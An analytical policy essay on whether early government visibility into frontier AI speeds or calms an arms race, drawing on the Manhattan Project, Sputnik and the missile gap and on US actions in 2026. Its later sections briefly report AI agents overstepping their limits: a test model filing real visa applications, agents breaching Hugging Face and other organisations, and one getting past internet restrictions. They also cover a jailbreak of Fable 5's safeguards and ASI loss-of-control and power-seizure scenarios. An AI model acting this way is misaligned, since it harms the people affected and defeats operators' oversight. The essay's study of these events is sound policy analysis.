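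The public mood helped bring about both the money for students and the dozen attack programmes. The money increased the country's scientific capacity without necessarily making anyone less careful, but the attack programmes were plainly militarization.

The Sputnik case gives the best evidence about surprise, because officials and the public knew different things. Officials had early and fairly accurate information and did not panic, as supporters of early visibility would predict. But informing officials did not calm the voters, journalists and members of Congress who later put pressure on them. The government had 22 months to prepare the public for a Soviet satellite and did not do so effectively. It is uncertain whether a franker warning would have worked, since people might have demanded a crash programme in 1956 instead.

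Sputnik also came only weeks after the missile test, which was a more direct threat. The missile alone would probably have led to some of the new military spending, so nobody can say how much of it came from the public's surprise.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 that it had organised mass production of them. Almost no reliable information about the missiles came out of the Soviet Union, and the American armed services made very different guesses from the same poor evidence.

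In 1960, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force expected 200, according to CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The forecasts mattered because American nuclear forces relied on bombers, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. An earlier estimate, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, warned that if the CIA's or the Air Force's forecast was right, the Soviets could severely damage most American bomber bases in a first salvo by the end of 1961.

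Bird and Bird note that the highest estimate came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from an exaggerated threat. The Air Force would operate the American missiles and bombers meant to counter that threat. People also leaked selected intelligence to opposition politicians, who used it to attack Eisenhower. Officers can sincerely believe in a threat that justifies their budget, so a biased estimate isn't necessarily dishonest. Because of such bias, the response can depend as much on which agency interprets the information as on the information itself.

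Better evidence arrived gradually. U-2 spy planes had photographed the main Soviet test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 flights. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for Western intelligence, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. Analysts still took until September to agree on a much lower figure, because they had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. On 6 September, estimates within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125 launchers, according to a CIA memorandum published by the State Department.

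The official estimate in September 1961 was that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Analysts had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas, so the top of the range allowed for sites they had missed. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. Accounts of the episode often say instead that the Soviets had only 4 missiles and the United States 40, and Emery-Xu and colleagues repeat these numbers.

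The true number may well have been near 4, since Bird and Bird report that the Soviets deployed their first intercontinental missile at only one operational site. The estimate covers only Soviet forces, so it can't confirm that the United States had 40. If that figure is right, officials in September 1961 would have seen an American lead of between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, not 10 to 1. Bird and Bird do conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

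The new evidence also improved the forecasts, as the figures for 1963 show.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental launchers or missiles in 1963 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 700 (mid-year) |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 400 (mid-year) |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 200 (mid-year) |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 250 (mid-year) |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 75 to 125 (mid-year) |
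| Later estimate of actual strength | 105 to 120 (October) |

The last figure is also an American estimate, from a document published by the State Department, but it is based on much better evidence about where the launchers were.

The correction undermined Khrushchev's claims of superiority during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Bird and Bird say it gave officials a basis for rethinking weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Yet the American missile force still grew enormously. Emery-Xu and colleagues put it at more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, though that date is slightly early for land-based missiles alone, which peaked at 1,054 in 1967.

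Officials in 1961 had some reason to continue. Although the September estimate had corrected the number of missiles the Soviets possessed, analysts still believed that Soviet leaders hoped for several hundred launchers as soon as practicable and could add 100 or more a year from 1963. The estimate also confirmed that 250 to 300 shorter-range launchers were operational, most of them within reach of Europe.

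By March 1963 this argument was weaker. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) assessed that the Soviets did not appear to be trying to outstrip or even match the United States in intercontinental weapons. The programmes that fear had started continued even after the fear proved unfounded. The build-up might have gone further without the correction, but the size of the final force cannot show whether it would have. The 1961 analysts also expected the growing number of protected American missile sites to influence Soviet plans, so an American response to a Soviet lead that did not exist could give the Soviets a reason to build more.

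Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate a country that takes risks because it privately believes it is far behind. The episode shows that such a belief can drive a build-up, but all three forecasts for mid-1961 were too high, and the paper's model leaves out such mistakes. The episode is better evidence that correcting a mistake could calm a race, provided the correction comes before officials have committed themselves.

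### What three cases can say about AI

The table compares the American government's position in each case.

| Case | Who informed officials | How early | What they believed about the rival | What better information changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Scientists, mostly refugees | Almost six years before the first bomb | Germany might be ahead, which was wrong | Little, because it came in 1944 |
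| Sputnik | US intelligence agencies | 22 months before launch | A launch was likely by the end of 1957, which was right | It kept officials calm but not the public |
| Missile gap | US intelligence agencies, misled partly by Soviet boasts | Forecasts a year or more ahead | The Soviets would have many more missiles than they did | Estimates and some purchasing plans, but not the growth of the force |

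Three cases cannot show how often early information slows or speeds up a race. People remember these episodes because they became races. Cases in which a government heard about a new weapon, judged it calmly and did nothing would be much less famous. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a different kind of case, South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own. If more cases like that were included, secrecy would look safer than it does in the missile gap.

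The cases also involve different kinds of information. Sputnik and the missile gap concerned what a foreign rival had. Only the fission case concerned domestic research, as early visibility into AI systems would. Even in the fission case, Szilard and his friends wanted the government to support their research, whereas a lab reporting under a disclosure law might want the government to leave it alone.

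The difference between a warning and a proof carries over to AI better, because it concerns how officials judge evidence. A lab that reports its plans at the start of training gives the government something like Einstein's letter, a serious possibility that is easy to put aside. Test results from a finished internal model are closer to the MAUD report, or even a working example. If officials react to AI as they did to fission, test results are much more likely than plans to lead to a large programme. They would also be more useful to an official deciding whether to require a pause.

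Verification would be harder with AI than it was with missiles. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile sites. They can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what the models inside it can do, and those models can be copied to another country as computer files. Correcting a false belief about a foreign lab might therefore take longer than the four years between the first Soviet missile test and the September 1961 estimate, unless the countries agreed to inspections or a well-placed source came forward.

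The biggest difference between those races and AI is the source of funding. In the 1940s and 1950s, governments were the only customers for atomic bombs and intercontinental missiles, and almost no large-scale work happened until they funded it. Private companies lead AI development and sell their models to a large civilian market. Officials could hardly speed up AI as dramatically as Roosevelt sped up the bomb, because AI labs are already well funded, while government funding for bomb research began at $6,000. Officials could still redirect AI work towards military uses, as proposals for a new Manhattan Project would.

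A civilian market also makes delay harder. Joliot's team refused to keep its results secret partly because it wanted funding for nuclear power, and AI companies have much larger commercial reasons to keep going. The bomb project barely moved when Roosevelt's committee did very little for almost two years. But if a government learned about a powerful AI system and did equally little, the labs would keep racing at whatever speed their customers, investors and rivals encouraged.

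## What did the US government do in 2026 as it learned more about frontier models?

US officials once had a legal right to be told early about large AI models. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to steal it, and share the results of their safety tests. The duty began at the planning stage, so it covered models that a lab might never release. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

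Voluntary testing continued. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's testers, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after public release. Three more developers later made similar agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Voluntary agreements let a civilian agency see some models early, but no federal rule required a lab to report a model it kept for its own use.

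### A quarrel over models the Pentagon already had

The first confrontation of 2026 was over models the Pentagon was already using. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

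On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to back down on the company's AI safeguards. If he refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force it to adapt its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the DPA allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side.

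Hegseth carried out the first threat on 3 March, when he formally excluded Anthropic under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Trump had already told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

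The courts disagreed. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March. On 27 August, she struck down the designation made under the older law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She did not think a company openly enforcing its contract terms fitted that description. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made its stated fear of sabotage hard to believe.

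In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). It upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system would fail in use because its supplier had built restrictions into the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who objected that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat.

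The appeals court may reconsider the case. By mid-October, Anthropic had asked all the court's judges to rehear it (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

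Of the four yardsticks, the dispute affected militarization most. Anthropic became less of a military supplier, but other labs saw what could happen to them if they refused the Pentagon's terms. The September ruling gives contractors a reason to leave safety restrictions out of their models, which would be bad for safety. The number of frontier competitors did not change, because Anthropic lost defence customers but kept building models. There is no sign that the dispute changed the pace of capability gains.

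The dispute supports critics' claim that security agencies want control over AI they depend on, but it is much weaker evidence that early information creates this desire. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April after at least six weeks of internal use, so its staff had the model by about 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. But the two sides were arguing about how the Pentagon could use Claude, and they could have had the same argument without Mythos.

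### Mythos and the executive order

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release but gave a limited group of organisations access to it, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. CAISI's testing agreement allowed officials to examine the model before the announcement, but if they tested it confidentially, outsiders would have no record of who learned what.

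The later contacts are clearer. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had worked closely with the government over the previous ten weeks as officials developed a new policy on frontier models. That work therefore began in about 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. The officials came from the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. The DPA threat came before the announcement and concerned a contract, so it is poor evidence that news of Mythos made officials want to take control of Anthropic.

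On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. The agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered frontier models.

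Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations that run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days end when the lab's partners get access, which may be well before public release. If a lab plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a lab could offer the government only a week.

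The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse puts into practice the idea that early warning gives defenders time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order depended on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

### What the order does not reach

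The order's biggest gap is internal deployment, because the period of government access ends with a planned release to partners. The framework extends to models under development, so a lab could ask whether it covers a model kept for the lab's own research, but the lab would have little reason to ask. The order does not require developers to report incidents or how much research AI does. Unlike the 2023 order, it also does not require them to report large training runs, the security of their model weights or the results of their safety tests.

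The threshold also considers only cyber capability. A model that greatly accelerated AI research, or helped someone make a biological weapon, would not meet it unless the model was also good at hacking. The order's section on frontier models cannot be used to require a licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

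The order could help safety by giving defenders time, but it does not require labs to spend more on safety or build models more slowly. It also moved responsibility for judging how dangerous a model is from a civilian testing body to an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, which is a modest form of militarization.

Three days later, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which aims to speed up the use of AI for national security. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and to help companies secure their data centres, as supporters of early visibility had wanted. Security officials who learn of a powerful model through the order are therefore under instructions to get such models into use. Critics of early visibility fear this combination. But the memorandum came too soon after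 the order to be a reaction to information the order produced.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order's secrecy. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the government's auditors a role. Independent researchers and smaller companies will not know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. An intelligence agency will also help decide which organisations get the strongest models first. She contrasts the order with medicine approval and vehicle safety regulation, where officials publish criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually check.

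Hickok herself gives the main defence of the secrecy: a public test would show foreign hackers which attacks the government can and can't detect. The secrecy also isn't total, since agencies may share assessments with developers. And because the framework is voluntary, a lab that distrusts the NSA can refuse to take part, at least formally.

These replies justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the rest of the process. The NSA could publish how many models it had designated, how long it kept each one and whether it asked for changes, and none of this would help a hacker. It could also give Congress the details in private. The order requires protection for developers' secrets and mentions "use" requirements for the models they hand over. Agencies could write these requirements to prohibit using models in operations if they were submitted for testing, but the order lets the agencies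 decide what the requirements are.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards to stop the public from using its hacking abilities. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

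*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive under its export-control powers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known use of its kind. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. According to CyberScoop, the report alarmed the administration.

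Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Anthropic later tested the technique and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

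In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government joined Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations in testing its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Part of the government therefore had early information about the product, but the government still restricted it three days after release because of a report from another company. This weakens the argument that early visibility prevents sudden reactions. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be before officials stepped in, so the earlier tests did not settle what to do when one appeared.

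On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

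The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, share reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing power for government research. The government exercised control first and obtained more information as a result, whereas critics of early visibility usually expect information to lead to control.

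Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry that the government could switch off its models. This makes it hard to tell how voluntary the new cooperation was. If labs open their models to officials because they fear another directive, the arrangement already has some features of soft nationalization.

The suspension probably had little effect on how fast AI capabilities improved. It interrupted sales, and Anthropic's other models remained available. It may also have slowed some research, because foreign employees could not use the company's best model for up to 18 days. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration who strongly criticised the directive, speculated that people worried about catastrophic risks might welcome it because it could slow development. But METR later measured an acceleration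 that already included a model Anthropic finished in July. The number of leading labs stayed the same, though OpenAI could keep selling a model that, according to Anthropic, had the same ability that Amazon's report showed.

In June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of officials acting on a model before its general release. They delayed customers' access but did not ask OpenAI to slow its research or redirect it towards weapons. But they made the request while the new framework was still unfinished, and Axios described the rules for companies as ad hoc.

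### How agencies put the order into practice

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the classified test and the voluntary framework. Because the test is secret, outsiders can judge its effects only from delayed releases and what companies choose to reveal. More is publicly known about CAISI, which seemed well placed to act as a civilian check on the NSA.

CAISI became weaker and more secretive. Hickok notes that within days of the order, news reports said the administration had asked it to stop publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress wanted to know why the assessments had stopped appearing. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, described a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had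 lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or tone down findings that were awkward for the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre influence and money. Either way, the plan to send sensitive reports to an independent civilian body looked less secure than it had a year earlier.

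On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published useful guidance for companies that train or test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find security mistakes, to prepare ways to stop agents quickly, and to start risky training only once leaders are satisfied with the assessment.

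Unlike the executive order's framework, these practices apply directly to work inside a lab before any release. If labs follow them, they will put more effort into safety and may sometimes delay a training run. But the practices are voluntary, and no regular public figures could show whether labs have changed what they do, since Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute covers a single week.

### Shares in the labs and a White House accord

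Another way for the state to gain influence is to own part of a lab. The government had already agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and share the returns with citizens.

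The effect on a race would depend on the rights attached to the shares. A fund that held small stakes in many companies and did not vote would have little say over what any lab built. A large stake with board seats would give officials early information and some control, and would amount to soft nationalization. Any stake would also give the government a financial interest in the labs' growth, which might make it less willing to order a pause.

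On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their AI systems behaved as intended, and to prevent those systems from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

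Audits could improve safety if the auditors see unreleased models and can report bad findings to someone with power to act. The accord does not limit how fast companies build stronger models. That week, Trump also repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centres, which would speed up development. He had dismissed the warnings that led Amodei to call for slower development earlier in September.

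### An intelligence chief in charge

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

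Trump asked the Force to make sure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026) and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that being first would help the country deal with the dangers.

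Clayton rejected a pause on more advanced models in an interview on 30 September, before Trump announced his appointment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he thought existing laws on consumer protection and product liability could deal with much of the harm, and he compared his approach to the way the government had promoted both aviation and air safety. The Force's charter likewise requires it to address threats without regulating so heavily that it holds back innovation.

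The Force's first case involved an odd form of early visibility. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to complete a practice form, but found the real one online when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

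Anthropic reported the incidents itself, some of them months after they happened. The Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned in a later statement that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". So when officials learned about a malfunctioning model, they demanded more information but did not take over the work or tell the lab to go faster.

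But they put Michael in charge of designing the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. Michael is a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic and celebrated its defeat in the appeals court. Labs would be reporting their failures through a system designed by someone whose department also wants to buy their models without restrictions. Most proposals for early visibility recommend that a civilian agency receive the reports first instead.

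The US still needed a better system for reporting AI incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned about the year's incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting.

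The Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Its conclusions are therefore due around 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the period is counted from the announcement on 4 October. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

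David Sacks, who leads the advisers, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the study will also draw on outside experts, including Nobel laureates. Its conclusions may depend a good deal on who interprets the evidence, as the American missile estimates of 1960 did.

Clayton also raised the risk of theft, citing the October arrest of an OpenAI employee as an example of how far people would go to overtake the United States. The FBI accused the employee of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research, products and dealings with the government. Clayton did not claim that a foreign state was behind it. A security agency that helps labs prevent such spying would protect their lead, but Clayton described this as a way to stay ahead of China,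 Russia, Iran and North Korea, and did not suggest using the lead to slow down.

The Force is a clear step up in militarization, because intelligence and defence officials now hold two of its four leading positions. Its effect on the pace of the AI race will depend on its recommendations. Congress may also change the plan after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (1 December), Wiblin saw signs of support in both parties for compulsory incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protections. He expected Trump to oppose any binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

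### What did slow the work

In 2026, the companies did more than the government to interrupt frontier model development. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

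In September, after another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

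The labs' pauses affected training itself, while the federal restrictions in June mostly affected customers. Lab staff had detailed evidence of what had gone wrong and the authority to stop the work at once. This fits the argument that early information about a dangerous system can lead people to slow down, though these people were company managers, not security officials. The managers may also have worried about lawsuits, customers or future regulation, so the pauses do not show what labs would do if the government took no interest.

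The pauses were also short or partial. METR's measurements at Anthropic ran into October, after the company's own pause, and METR still found benchmark scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a lab that stopped completely for two weeks would lose almost four weeks of progress at the old rate. That loss would matter to a company in a close race, but it is a small part of a year's development.

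### Why the order of events is weak evidence

During 2026, officials learned more about frontier models and the government became much more involved with the labs. But what prompted each government action weakens the case that officials' growing knowledge caused this involvement.

| Government action | What prompted it | What officials knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic, March | Its refusal to allow two military uses | The Pentagon already used Claude |
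| Executive Order 14409, June | It followed the announcement of Mythos and weeks of talks with Anthropic | CAISI could test models before release |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June | Amazon's report on a released model | The government had helped test the safeguards |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | The government's request to OpenAI | Officials knew of the model before its general release |
| Demand for immediate incident reports, October | Anthropic's disclosure about a model in testing | Anthropic reported some incidents months later |

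The limits on GPT-5.6 most closely match early visibility, and the exclusion of Anthropic matches it least. The Fable case falls in between because officials had early information but acted on something they learned after the release.

More capable models could also explain both trends. A model that can break into well-defended networks gives a lab more to report and the government more reason to act. Mythos would have alarmed officials once it was announced, even if nobody had briefed them earlier. Isolating the effect of early notice would require comparing Mythos with a similar model that officials learned about late.

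Politics also influenced the government's response. The administration was hostile to Anthropic before the Fable directive, which some observers saw as further punishment. Trump already wanted the United States to stay ahead of China before he created the Force, and voters grew more worried about AI as the November elections approached. Given these pressures, the government could have responded in much the same way even if it had learned far less, and another president could have responded differently to the same information.

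## How would China and other rivals react?

The Chinese government would probably not see a confidential report from an American lab to CAISI, but it might well notice accompanying changes, such as security clearances for researchers, new military contracts, or intelligence officials taking charge of AI policy. A foreign government's reaction to early reporting would therefore depend a great deal on how military the arrangement looked from outside.

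### How early visibility looks from abroad

Chinese analysts could reasonably suspect that American agencies want early access to models so they can use them. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told agencies to bring the most advanced models into national security work, and the director of national intelligence now chairs the Super Intelligence Force. If American officials said they looked at unreleased models only to check their safety, a foreign government could not easily confirm it, because the same briefing can be used for a safety review or to plan cyberattacks. Keeping the arrangement secret might not help either, since the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the West had a bomb project when papers on fission stopped appearing in physics journals.

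A foreign government might also learn what the agency learned, through a leak or a spy. The news could calm that government, but only if it had overestimated the American lead. A stolen fragment of a report could mislead it, as poor evidence about Soviet missiles misled American officials before 1961.

But learning about unreleased systems early can also make a government a better partner in negotiations. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no lab would let AI systems run research without human supervision. A government that didn't know how its own labs worked could not honestly make that promise, and it would not notice if a lab broke it. It would also struggle to convince a rival that a rumour of a breakthrough was false.

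### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that justify a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) also make the race extremely dangerous. ASI means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive.

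ASI would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could overcome that country's ability to retaliate. China or Russia would therefore see an American ASI project as a threat to its own survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Even a country with no hope of building ASI itself could launch such an attack.

A large American lead might provoke a rival to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not noticed the importance of artificial superintelligence, could not tell how close the Americans were to building it, or believed they might still win. If rivals hadn't noticed its importance, there would be no race. Hiding the Americans' progress would be very hard because the project would be so large. And if rivals thought they could still win, the race would be too close to leave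 time for safety work. The risk of attack complicates the argument that agencies should protect a lab's lead to give it time to be careful. But if security is poor, a rival can steal the research and keep pace.

A lead in AI would be decisive only if capabilities grew very quickly, but quick growth would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, because they would have little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the AI obeyed its owners, the few people in command of it could use it to seize power at home.

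Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The table shows what one state gets in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both Nash equilibria, though both states prefer mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

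These numbers are only illustrative, but they can show how much a state must trust its rival before holding back makes sense. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. So the greater the benefit of avoiding a race, the less reliable verification has to be.

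In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that if it builds an ASI, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build one, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. So it builds ASI. Intelligence that lowered the estimate for China to 5% would reverse the decision, as would tests inside an American lab that raised the estimated risk of losing control to 30%. Early visibility could give officials those test results before the lab finished its work.

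One objection is that leaders decide whether to race, and their interests may differ from those of their citizens. A president or party leader might expect ASI to keep them in power. If racing alone were therefore worth 12 to that leader, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. If it were worth 9, the leader would hold back only if more than 50% sure that the rival would too. The concentration of power that *The Manhattan Trap* counts as a danger would attract such a leader. It might also worry the Chinese Communist Party less than American voters, because the party already governs without competitive elections. Time in office matters too, because a president with two years left would suffer the political damage of restraint and might see little of the benefit.

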